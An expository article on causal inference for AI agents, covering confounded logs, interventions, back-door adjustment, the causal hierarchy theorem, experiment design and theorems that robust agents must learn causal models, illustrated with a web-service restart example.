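# Causal reasoning in AI agents acting where causal structure is unknown

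## Observation, intervention and hidden causes

Causal reasoning is reasoning about how the world would change if somebody did one thing rather than another. An AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, depends on it whenever it acts. A software agent that looks after a web service has to work out whether a restart will bring the service back, and a program that advises doctors has to work out which of two drugs will help the patient. Many such systems learn largely from observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody set the variables as part of a test. These records are useful for learning which things occur together. It is harder to learn from them what an action will cause, because important causes may be missing from the records or may look just like effects.

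The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this problem, which is older than AI, with symptoms and diseases. A statistician could know the full joint distribution of the two, meaning how often every combination of symptom and disease occurs, and still be unable to tell from it whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Probability theory has rules for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, but no rule for how one part of a distribution should change when somebody alters another part. That requires an assumption about which relationships stay fixed when conditions change. Pearl therefore holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

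### Graphs, models and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and everything that X affects, directly or through other variables, is a descendant of X. In the standard case, following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. An arrow is a fairly weak claim, since it means only that there may be a direct effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect.

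A structural causal model is a causal graph together with a rule for each variable that produces it from its causes and chance. For example, when a web service fails, its operators may restart it or leave it alone. Load, the amount of traffic on the service, depends only on chance. The operators' decision depends on load and chance, and recovery depends on load, the decision and chance. So the graph has three arrows: load → restart, load → recovery, and restart → recovery.

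Now suppose the operators could see the load on a monitor, but the log records only their decisions and the outcomes. For anyone who learns from the log, though not for the operators, load is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both an action and its apparent result. Causal graphs often show a hidden confounder as a dashed, two-headed arrow between the action and the result.

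An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The notation is do(X = x), or do(x) for short. In the graph, every arrow into X disappears and all the others stay. In the structural causal model, the constant x replaces the rule for X. This gives two quantities that look alike on paper:

- P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to take the value x.
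- P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody made X take the value x in every case.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, that conditioning on a variable only narrows attention to a subset of cases, whereas intervening changes the system. Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so low sales on a given day predict low crime that day, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the amount of crime. The notation also carries a tacit assumption that the intervention has no side effects. For the web service, this means that a restart by an agent has to do the same thing to the service as a restart by an operator.

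### A restart that looks helpful

Some numbers for the web service show how far apart the two quantities can be. Load is low or high with probability 0.5 each. Operators restart the service in 80% of low-load cases and 20% of high-load cases. At low load the service recovers with probability 0.8 after a restart and 0.9 if the operators leave it alone. At high load the figures are 0.3 and 0.4. Over 1,000 failures, the expected counts are these:

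| Load | Operators' choice | Failures | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Restart | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Low | Leave alone | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| High | Restart | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| High | Leave alone | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Anyone who has the load column can see that a restart costs ten percentage points at either load. The agent does not have that column. It sees 500 restarts with 350 recoveries, and 500 failures without a restart, of which 250 ended in recovery:

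P(recovery | restart) = 350/500 = 70%

P(recovery | no restart) = 250/500 = 50%

On this evidence a restart seems to add twenty points. But when the agent itself acts, its choice no longer depends on load, so each choice meets low and high load half the time:

P(recovery | do(restart)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

P(recovery | do(no restart)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%

The restart does harm. It looked helpful because operators mostly restarted the service when load was low, and at low load the service tends to recover anyway. More logs would not help, because a million failures would only give more precise estimates of the same 70% and 50%.

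The agent cannot tell from the log alone whether the 70% reflects the effect of restarting. If another service's operators decided on restarts by coin toss, and restarting caused recovery to rise from 50% to 70%, its log would be statistically identical to the first one, but the right advice would be the opposite. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states that, for this graph, it is impossible to compute P(y | do(x)) from the joint distribution of x and y alone unless there is extra structure in how the hidden variable enters.

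Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where the reversal is even starker. Patients' ages, which the learner cannot see, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with an age of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below a somewhat lower threshold. If that threshold is 0.3, the recorded recovery rate is 0% under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1. If physicians gave everybody the same treatment, 40% would recover under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1. Treatment 0 is better, but it looks worse in the records because only the oldest patients received it.

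### Computing an effect from records

Sometimes records do suffice. The starting point is that a causal graph splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. For the service, with l for load, x for the choice and y for the outcome:

P(l, x, y) = P(l) P(x | l) P(y | x, l)

An intervention on x replaces the process behind one factor, P(x | l), and leaves the other processes alone. So the distribution after the intervention is the same product with that factor struck out:

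P(l, y | do(x)) = P(l) P(y | x, l)

This is the truncated factorisation. In general, for variables V₁, …, Vₙ and an intervention on a set of variables X,

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product over all Vᵢ outside X,

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ, and any combination of values that contradicts x gets probability zero. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, make this formula their test for whether a graph with its probabilities is causal at all: it has to give the right answer for every possible intervention.

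Summing over load turns the formula for the service into an instance of the back-door adjustment formula. For a suitable set of variables Z,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula takes the rate at which y follows x within each group of cases that share a value of Z, then averages those rates, weighting each group by its share of all cases. Ordinary conditioning averages the same rates but weights them by P(z | x), each group's share of the cases where x occurred. In the restart example, the weights account for the whole difference between the 70% from conditioning, which weights low and high load 80 to 20, and the 55% from the formula, which weights them 50 to 50.

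Pearl, Glymour and Jewell apply the formula to a drug trial with 700 patients, in which sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. The pooled figures make the drug look harmful. After adjusting for sex, they estimate that 83.2% of patients would recover if everybody took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did. They also use the derivation to show why randomised experiments work. When a coin toss determines who gets the drug, no arrow runs into the drug variable, so P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)) and no adjustment is needed.

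Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the back-door criterion to test whether a set of variables Z is suitable. Z must contain no descendants of X, and it must block every back-door path, which is a path from X to Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. A path is any trail of arrows, whichever way they point. Z blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where the arrows do not collide. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows meet head to head at a variable and Z contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants.

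The criterion does not require the hidden cause itself. Suppose the operators never saw the load and went by a warning light, which is green in 90% of low-load cases and 10% of high-load cases. They restart in 87.5% of green cases and 12.5% of red ones, which works out at the same 80% and 20% as before. If the log includes the light, it blocks the path restart ← light ← load → recovery. Recovery after a restart is then 75% under green and 35% under red; without one it is 85% and 45%. Green and red are equally common, so the averages are 55% and 65%, which is correct, although nobody ever logged the load. (This does need some restarts and some non-restarts under each colour. Had the operators restarted always on green and never on red, half of the needed rates would be missing.)

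Suppose instead that the operators watched the load directly and did not use the light, though the log recorded it. The light is still 90% accurate, but adjusting for it gives 62% with a restart and 58% without. The agent would conclude that restarting helps by four points, when it actually hurts by ten. The lights, choices and outcomes in this log are also consistent with operators who followed the light, so the agent cannot use the log to check its assumption that they did. Pearl claims more generally that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding.

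Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. In another version of the drug example, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell replace sex with blood pressure measured at the end of the study. Adjusting for blood pressure gives the wrong answer because the drug affects the patient partly by changing it. The agent would make the same kind of mistake if it adjusted for memory use measured after a restart.

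Identification means showing that the effect of an action can be computed from the available data and stated assumptions. The most common assumption in practice is that there are no unmeasured confounders. If that holds, P(y | x) within groups of similar cases can be used in place of P(y | do(x)). If identification fails, the data may still limit the effect to a range.

### Graphs that observation cannot separate

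So far the graph was known and a variable was missing. The opposite case is also common: every variable is in the log and the arrows are in doubt. Suppose the log now records memory use (high or low), response time (slow or fast) and errors (many or few). Two accounts of them are:

- A chain, memory → response time → errors. Full memory slows the service, and slow requests fail.
- A fork, memory ← response time → errors. Slow requests pile up in memory, and slow requests also fail.

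In both accounts, memory and errors are associated but become independent once response time is fixed. Neither account implies any other independence. Different graphs that imply the same independences, like these two, are called Markov equivalent. If m is memory, r is response time and e is errors, the chain gives P(m) P(r | m) P(e | r), and the fork gives P(r) P(m | r) P(e | r). Since P(m) P(r | m) and P(r) P(m | r) both equal P(m, r), any distribution that fits one graph fits the other exactly.

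To predict whether freeing memory will reduce errors, an agent has to know whether the chain or the fork is right. Suppose memory use is high in half of all cases, responses are slow in 90% of high-memory cases and 10% of low-memory cases, and many errors occur in 90% of slow cases and 10% of fast ones. Many errors then occur in 50% of all cases, but in only 18% of low-memory cases. If the chain is right, do(memory = low) lowers the rate of many errors to 18%. If the fork is right, freeing memory doesn't change response time, and the rate stays at 50%. The agent can therefore tell which of the two is right by freeing memory enough times to measure the rate. This is a discriminating experiment, a test whose result depends on which of the competing causes is real.

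Freeing memory does not distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, errors → response time → memory, which belongs to the same equivalence class. Both graphs predict that freeing memory changes neither response time nor errors. Squires and Uhler (2022) work through the same set of three-variable graphs in *Causal Structure Learning*, a review of methods for learning graphs from data, and find that an intervention on the first variable distinguishes the chain from the other two graphs but does not distinguish those two from each other. That takes a further intervention, for instance on response time, which would change errors under the fork but not under the reversed chain.

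Observation alone can't distinguish graphs that are Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures, which are places where two variables with no arrow between them both point into a third. The graph memory → response time ← errors has a v-structure, so it isn't equivalent to the other three. In this graph, memory and errors are independent overall but dependent once response time is fixed, so an agent could rule it out from the log alone.

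Squires and Uhler list several ways to break ties without acting. For example, if every effect is linear and the random part of each variable is not normally distributed, the agent can infer the direction of the arrows from the data. These methods replace an experiment with an assumption about the form of the causal rules, and the agent may have no good reason to believe that assumption. Even inferring graphs from independences requires an assumption, called faithfulness, that no effects cancel out. If a restart helped recovery by clearing memory and hurt it equally by emptying a cache, it would appear to have no effect. Exact cancellation would be very unlikely, but near cancellation is harder to dismiss because it looks the same in a small sample.

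### Agents that act on what they have learned

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, such as "always restart" or "restart if the light is green". Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy would have done. In the restart example, the best policy is never to restart, which gives 65% recovery. An agent that trusts the log and always restarts gets 55%, so its regret is ten percentage points per failure.

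Behavioural cloning means training a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. An agent that cannot see the load and clones the operators would restart half the time, at random. This happens to give 60% recovery, the same as the operators get, because a restart lowers recovery by ten percentage points whatever the load. If the recovery rate for low load without a restart were 70% instead of 90%, restarts would help at low load and hurt at high load, and the operators would reach 58% while the clone would reach 55%. The operators would do better because they match the action to the load, which the clone cannot see. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against naive copying because, when expert and learner see different things, reproducing how often the expert takes each action may not reproduce the expert's results.

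A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and use. Richens and Everitt treat many such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data, including soft interventions, which change the rule behind a variable without fixing its value. If traffic grows until load is high in 80% of failures, the recovery rate falls to 40% with a restart and 50% without, while the four rates in the table stay the same. An agent that had learned those four rates could work out the new figures at once, but one that had learned only "70% after a restart" could not. The 70% figure would stop holding even if traffic stayed the same. Once the agent takes over from the operators and always restarts, it changes the rule behind the restart variable, and the recovery rate after a restart becomes 55%.

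An agent can lack four kinds of knowledge about the causal structure, and they call for different remedies. Some variables may be unmeasured, like load in the operators' log. The agent may not know whether an arrow exists, for example whether restarting one service affects its neighbours. It may not know an arrow's direction, as with memory and response time. Even with a complete and correct graph, it may not know how strong an effect is, or whether it helps or hurts. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this last case with their clinic example. Changing one sign in the rule for recovery makes treatment 1 raise the age threshold instead of lowering it. The causal graph stays the same, but the better treatment becomes the worse one.

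## Theory: what records and self-chosen actions cannot settle

The operators' log fits opposite accounts of what a restart does, and this is one case of a general limit. To state it, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, start from a scheme of Pearl's that sorts questions into three layers:

- Seeing covers probabilities such as P(y | x). How often did the service recover after operators restarted it?
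- Doing covers P(y | do(x)). How often would it recover if somebody restarted it every time?
- Imagining covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if things had gone differently. Yesterday's restart failed. Would the service have recovered if the operators had left it alone?

Their medical example gives a different answer about a drug at each layer. In this invented population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have hypertension, and physicians usually give the drug to patients with hypertension. Resistant patients always survive on the drug, and the others always die on it. In the records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive. If everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

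Experiments cannot always answer third-layer questions about what would have happened under a different action. At low load, the service fails to recover in 20% of cases when operators restart it and in 10% when they leave it alone. Given these rates, anywhere from half to all of the failed restarts could be cases where the service would have recovered if left alone. More trials of each option do not narrow this range, because nobody can both restart a failing service and leave it alone on the same occasion.

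### The causal hierarchy theorem

For a given structural causal model, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every other model that agrees with that model on all lower-layer probabilities also agrees with it on all higher-layer probabilities. Data from the lower layer would then answer every question at the higher layer. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the models with any such collapse form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models would therefore have zero probability of containing a collapse.

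People usually summarise this by saying that the layers "almost always" remain distinct. The exceptions occur only between doing and imagining. If X is a coin toss and Y copies X, for example, experiments settle every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because every model has another that produces identical records but different effects. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove this by constructing the second model. If the original variables depend on one another, the second model has one hidden cause that sets them all, and no arrows among them. If they are all independent, the second model adds a dependence that does not show in the records.

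For the restart log, the rival model with one hidden cause gives a 60% recovery rate whether or not anybody restarts the service, although the true rates are 55% and 65%. The log does rule out some answers. It records 1,000 failures, and in 350 of them the service recovered after a restart. Those 350 recoveries would still have happened if operators had restarted every time. Had they also restarted the service in the 500 cases they left alone, anywhere from none to all of those could have recovered, so the recovery rate for always restarting lies between 35% and 85%. By the same reasoning, the rate for never restarting lies between 25% and 75%.

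An example from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues shows what information records can lack. Two fair coins determine whether a patient gets a treatment and whether the patient recovers. In the first model, the first coin decides treatment, the second decides recovery, and the treatment does nothing. In the second model, patients get the treatment exactly when the coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, and also if they are treated when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. The records never include that last case, because patients whose coins don't match aren't treated. In both models, each combination of treatment and recovery has a probability of one quarter. But if everyone is treated, 50% recover in the first model and 75% in the second.

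Neither a longer log nor a bigger model can separate rival causal models that share the whole distribution. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove that a suitable arrangement of neural networks can match any structural causal model with finitely many values per variable on all three layers (observations, interventions and counterfactuals). But training such a network to reproduce the records perfectly almost never determines its predictions about interventions, because many settings of its weights fit the records equally well and predict different effects.

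The theorem is about inference without assumptions, and its authors warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. The operators' log was enough when the graph was known and the warning light was logged. The difficulty is justifying such assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to derive arbitrary counterfactuals from the data. This holds even for a learner who receives a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at every step and knows the order in which the variables occur.

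### What experiments can settle

Experiments can settle a great deal about the second layer. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked out how many it takes to recover the whole graph of N variables. Each experiment randomises some of the variables and leaves the rest alone. What it reveals about any given pair depends on how many of the two the experimenter randomises:

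- With one randomised, it reveals whether an arrow runs from that variable to the other.
- With neither randomised, it reveals whether an arrow connects them, though in the worst case not which way the arrow points.
- With both randomised, it reveals nothing about the pair.

Each pair therefore needs a test of direction plus either a test of connection or a test of the opposite direction. For eight variables, three experiments give every pair a test of direction. With the variables numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, the first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of the two variables and not the other. A round of plain observation supplies the tests of connection.

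If an experiment can randomise several variables at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough to determine the causal structure among N variables, and in the worst case necessary. If an experiment can randomise only one variable, the number is N − 1. For 1,000 variables, the two formulas give 10 and 999 experiments. For the three variables memory use, response time and errors, both give two.

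These numbers count experimental set-ups, not trials, because Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each experiment reveals the true independences. The agent could find out whether restarting helps with a single experiment, by tossing a coin after each failure to decide whether to restart. But it would need about 750 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference at the 5% significance level.

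The counts also assume no feedback loops, biased sampling or hidden confounders. Most work on learning graphs from interventions assumes there are no hidden confounders, according to *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023). If there are some, the logarithmic saving can disappear. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) proves that for some graphs, any plan fixed in advance needs a number of interventions proportional to the number of variables, just to find the arrows among the observed ones.

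*Computationally and statistically efficient learning of causal Bayes nets using path queries* (2017) explains that intervening on every variable in turn reveals which ones affect which, because setting a variable cuts its link to any hidden cause. Locating the hidden confounders takes more data, which *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) attributes to the need for accurate estimates of effects within subgroups. Its main result is that an agent that repeatedly chooses among interventions can still bring its average regret towards zero after learning only part of the graph.

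### Why acting does not correct a false belief

An agent may not correct its causal mistakes through experience, even though it sets variables whenever it acts. The agent that trusts the log and always restarts the service sees 55% recovery. This is better than the 50% recorded in the log for leaving the service alone, so the agent keeps restarting. Its own data on restarts are as good as an experiment's, but its only data on leaving the service alone come from the confounded log, so it never learns that the true recovery rate without a restart is 65%.

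A more careful agent would have reason for suspicion, because the operators' overall recovery rate was 60%. If the mix of failures has not changed, it could also combine the two sources. Restarting every time brings 550 recoveries per 1,000 failures, and 350 of those are in the log. In the 500 cases the operators left alone, restarts would therefore have brought 200 recoveries, while leaving the service alone brought 250. So the operators were right not to restart in those cases. But the agent still can't tell what would have happened if they had left the other 500 alone too, so the recovery rate for never restarting could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

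Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) define this kind of trap formally in *Unintended Consequences*. Their agent assigns probabilities to causal models and picks the action with the highest expected value, including the value of anything it expects to learn. The agent is in a steady state if its action is optimal given its beliefs and the results of that action leave those beliefs unchanged. The restarting agent reaches a steady state when it becomes certain that the figures are 55% and 50%.

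One example is a tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that otherwise the sun would not rise. The sun rises after the ritual whether the belief is true or false. Skipping the ritual once would expose the mistake, but the tribe believes that would be disastrous. Considering the value of information would not change the tribe's decision, because it gives no probability to any model in which skipping the ritual would teach it something useful.

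A colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, overlooking that people might breed them. He expects the number of snakes to fall, but it rises, and he has to revise his beliefs. He discovers his mistake because it led him to offer the bounty, the one action that could expose it.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and its initial set of models includes the true one, though its beliefs there may be false. With chance involved, the agent may never settle. Suppose it considers only two models. In one, going right succeeds 75% of the time and going left 50%, and in the other the figures are swapped. In reality, both succeed 50% of the time. Going right for long enough produces results that favour the model in which left is better, and going left does the reverse, so the agent switches back and forth forever.

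They also describe an agent that knows it may be missing something and puts a value on surprises it can't foresee. It is inclined to experiment mainly when its familiar options give poor results, so a false belief that still leads to 55% recovery might last a long time.

A belief can also confirm itself by changing the world. A placebo works partly because the patient expects it to. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019), in *Causality and deceit*, prove that whenever a process depends on which model people hold of it, some model makes its own predictions come true. They assume that every model describes some process, that every process has a model which observation cannot tell apart from it, and that fixing one of a process's inputs has a matching operation on its model. Write q(m, a) for the outcome when people hold model m and the other causes are a. The proof has the same structure as the construction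 of a computer program that prints its own code:

1. For any models m and n, let S(m, n) be the model that predicts whatever m predicts when n is one of its inputs.
2. Let G be a model of the process q(S(m, m), a), with m and a as inputs.
3. Let C = S(G, G). By step 1, C predicts for a whatever G predicts for the inputs G and a. By step 2, that is q(S(G, G), a), which is q(C, a).

So C correctly predicts what happens when people hold C. This trap differs from the restart, where the agent's belief is false and does not affect the recovery rates. The theorem also does not show how likely a learner is to arrive at such a model.

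### A claimed limit on fine-tuned language models

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the way language models learn limits their ability to do causal discovery. The limit would apply to fine-tuning (further training on examples), training on preferences between answers, and in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt. Their test case is the benchmark Corr2Cause. Each item lists the correlations and independences among a few lettered variables and states a hypothesis, such as that A and B have a common effect. The right answer is yes only if the hypothesis holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

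Their theorem is about kernel predictors, which score an input z by s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩. Here φ(z) is a vector of features that training leaves fixed, and w is a vector of learned weights. Suppose w has length at most B, the feature vectors have length at most κ, and the features of two candidate answers, z⁺ and z⁻, have a normalised similarity of at least 1 − δ. Then

s(z⁺) − s(z⁻) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

With limited weights, a tiny difference in features can't become a large difference in score. If B and κ are both 1 and δ is 0.0001, the scores differ by at most 0.014. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks like 1/d² for graphs with d variables, because the list of correlations gets longer as d grows while the decisive part of the text stays the same length.

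The inequality holds if the two feature vectors have equal length, a condition that the proof needs but the theorem does not state. It applies to a neural network only in the "lazy" regime, where training barely changes the network's internal features. Roy and Parbhoo assume this regime and do not measure whether their fine-tuned models are in it. They acknowledge that the theorem would not cover a network that learns new features. Even in the lazy regime, the weights needed for a fixed gap in scores grow only in proportion to d, so going from 6 variables to 24 would require weights four times as large.

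The paper's main illustration does not support its argument. It compares a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. These graphs are Markov equivalent, as the paper's appendix assumes, but the illustration is presented as a case where two graphs that are not Markov equivalent produce identical premises and need opposite answers. No method, with or without a kernel, could use such a premise to distinguish them. They also cannot need opposite answers to the same hypothesis, because the right answer depends only on the premise and the hypothesis.

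The experimental evidence is also weak. On the original benchmark, which has up to six variables, a small language model (LLaMA-7B) scores an F1 of 92.0 after fine-tuning. F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false positives. Roy and Parbhoo cite earlier findings, however, that such models fail when the variables are renamed. For larger graphs, they built an extended benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, but the correct answer to all 18,000 test items is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Their method scores 83% or 86% (the paper gives both figures), and a fine-tuned model scores 52%.

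The fine-tuned model's accuracy falls from 70% on the smallest of these graphs to 35% on the largest, which the paper attributes to the kernel limit. But in the full dataset, the share of items whose correct answer is yes rises from 16% at 7 variables to 46% at 18 or more. A model that had only learned to answer yes more often to longer premises would show the same decline.

Their proposed solution is Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO). A language model proposes candidate graphs, and an outside program starts by giving each the same probability. The program then picks the most informative question of the form "does B change under do(A)?" and asks the language model. The program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer, lowers that of the others, and repeats the process for up to 20 rounds.

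On the original benchmark, this way of questioning raised GLM-5.1's F1 from 34.2 to 93.2 without any training. The convergence theorem does not explain the gain. For the eight candidates and 10% error rate used in the experiments, its formula gives one round, but one yes-or-no answer cannot single out one graph among eight. The proof assumes that every question separates the true graph from all the other candidates.

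A-CBO's "experiments" are questions to a language model that is given only a list of correlations among lettered variables, so A-CBO never intervenes on anything. Roy and Parbhoo treat the model's answers as equivalent to physical experiments because they assume it answers correctly more than half the time. But if a chain and a fork both fit the list, the list doesn't determine what do(A) would change. An agent that frees memory on a real server and counts the errors gets information that was not in the log, but A-CBO has no such source of new information.

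### What the theorems leave open about trained agents

The causal hierarchy theorem limits learners that have only records and make no assumptions, but few AI agents fit that description. Some learn from text written by people, which includes second-hand evidence about the effects of actions, such as reports of drug trials and repairs. Others learn by trial and error, so they act throughout their training. Xia and colleagues quote Pearl's prediction that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions if they use only observational data and have no causal model.

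The theorem also does not rule out answering particular questions. If a layer does not collapse, at least one question about the layer above stays unsettled, but it may not be one the agent needs to answer. A measure-zero set can also contain systems that people build. Ibeling and Icard point out that experiments settle every counterfactual in a fully deterministic model, and some software in a controlled test environment is close to fully deterministic.

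Similarly, the work on steady states shows that an agent can get stuck but does not estimate how often trained agents do. An agent that left the service alone in one out of twenty failures, chosen at random, would eventually find the 65%. These theorems do not address whether training produces agents that experiment like this.

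## Theory: why capable agents must have learned how their world works

The theorems above establish what an agent can infer from its data, but others establish what an agent must have learned to perform as well as it does. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, however its designers built and trained it. In an environment that never changes, an agent can do well using rules of thumb that involve no causes.

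### Conditions of the robust-agents theorem

The agent in this theorem makes a single decision. The outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, which depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. Four conditions apply:

- The decision must not change any environment variable that affects the utility. Labelling an image meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- Anyone who wants to extract the causal model must know the utility function and the list of environment variables. The list has to include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.
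- No single policy may be best under every possible distribution of the environment variables.
- The agent must have low regret under every local intervention and every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant or swapping its two values. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with set probabilities.

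The theorem does not apply to the original restart example, because leaving the service alone is best at either load. An agent can therefore cope with any change in traffic without knowing anything about load.

The agent is told which intervention has happened but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions there and watch the results, so to decide well, the doctor must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. An agent that has to notice the change for itself has a harder task, so it must know at least as much.

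Under these conditions, the agent's optimal policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, except in a set of cases with measure zero. One such case is a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, because an agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond to it.

### Extracting the model from the agent's choices

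The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. To see how, take the version of the restart example in which restarting gains ten percentage points of recovery at low load and loses ten at high load, and let the recovery rate at each load be the utility. Suppose a backup job sometimes runs on the same machines. Load is low with probability 0.2 while the job runs and 0.8 while it does not. An observer knows the recovery rates but not these two probabilities, and does not know whether the job affects load at all. The observer can work this out from the agent's choices:

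1. The observer asks what the agent would do if somebody forced the backup job to run. The agent would leave the service alone, because restarting would cost six points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6).
2. The observer then describes a mixture. With probability q somebody forces the job to run, and otherwise somebody forces load to be low. Restarting now gains −6q + 10(1 − q) points.
3. The observer varies q and finds that the agent restarts when q is below 0.625 and leaves the service alone when it is above.
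4. At q = 0.625 the two choices must be equally good. The observer can therefore solve for the gain from restarting while the job runs, which is −10 × 0.375/0.625 = −6 points. This means that P(low load | do(job runs)) is 0.2.

The same steps with the job switched off give 0.8. Since the two probabilities differ, the job affects load. The full proof works in this way from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, then to those causes' own causes.

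Real agents are not optimal. If the agent's regret can be as high as one point, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27 instead of 0.2. If the regret could exceed six points, the agent might restart even while the job runs, and the observer would learn very little from its choices. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. The extracted graph may lack arrows for effects that are small compared with the regret, but it never contains a false arrow.

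Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and one arrow between them. Even with a regret limit of 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions, they recovered the arrow's direction in about 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The agents were simulations that picked at random between the two decisions whenever both were within the regret limit, so the experiment tests the extraction method but doesn't show what trained agents learn.

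Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under all these interventions, and for other utility functions too. Learning to cope with the interventions is therefore equivalent to learning the causal model, which limits what training can guarantee. For example, a system that predicts a disease from symptoms must have learned that the disease causes the symptoms if it is to stay accurate when either changes for outside reasons. Records of the two are not enough to establish this without further assumptions, so no training method can guarantee such accuracy from the records alone.

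### Agents whose actions change their environment

Most agents change their environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that these agents must also have learned a causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts. The paper also identifies conditions under which the full model can be recovered from one robust agent. An observer can then use that model to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

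*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), a workshop paper by the same researchers, illustrates the idea with an AI that controls a lawn sprinkler. The AI knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its utility is higher when the grass is wet and lower when it uses the sprinkler. Its decision affects utility partly by wetting the grass, and the original theorem does not allow such indirect effects.

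The algorithm in the workshop paper needs an agent that is optimal under every shift. The observer must also already know which variables are directly connected to the decision, and the probabilities of whatever the decision directly affects. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and can learn from the agent only how likely rain is in each month. So the algorithm would not help an operator who wants to know what a restart does, because the algorithm takes the action's direct effect as an input.

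*Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), a short overview of this research, suggests extracting the causal beliefs of agents that are not optimal, such as their beliefs about which parts of their environment are safe to manipulate.

### Agents that pursue many goals

An agent may also face one unchanging environment and many different goals. Researchers have long disputed whether such an agent needs a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that it does if it reliably achieves long sequences of goals. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to the world directly, because the world is its own best model.

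The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities, called transition probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching a given state and then taking a given action. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent has failure rate d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance.

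Suppose an action in some state leads to a particular next state with probability P. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

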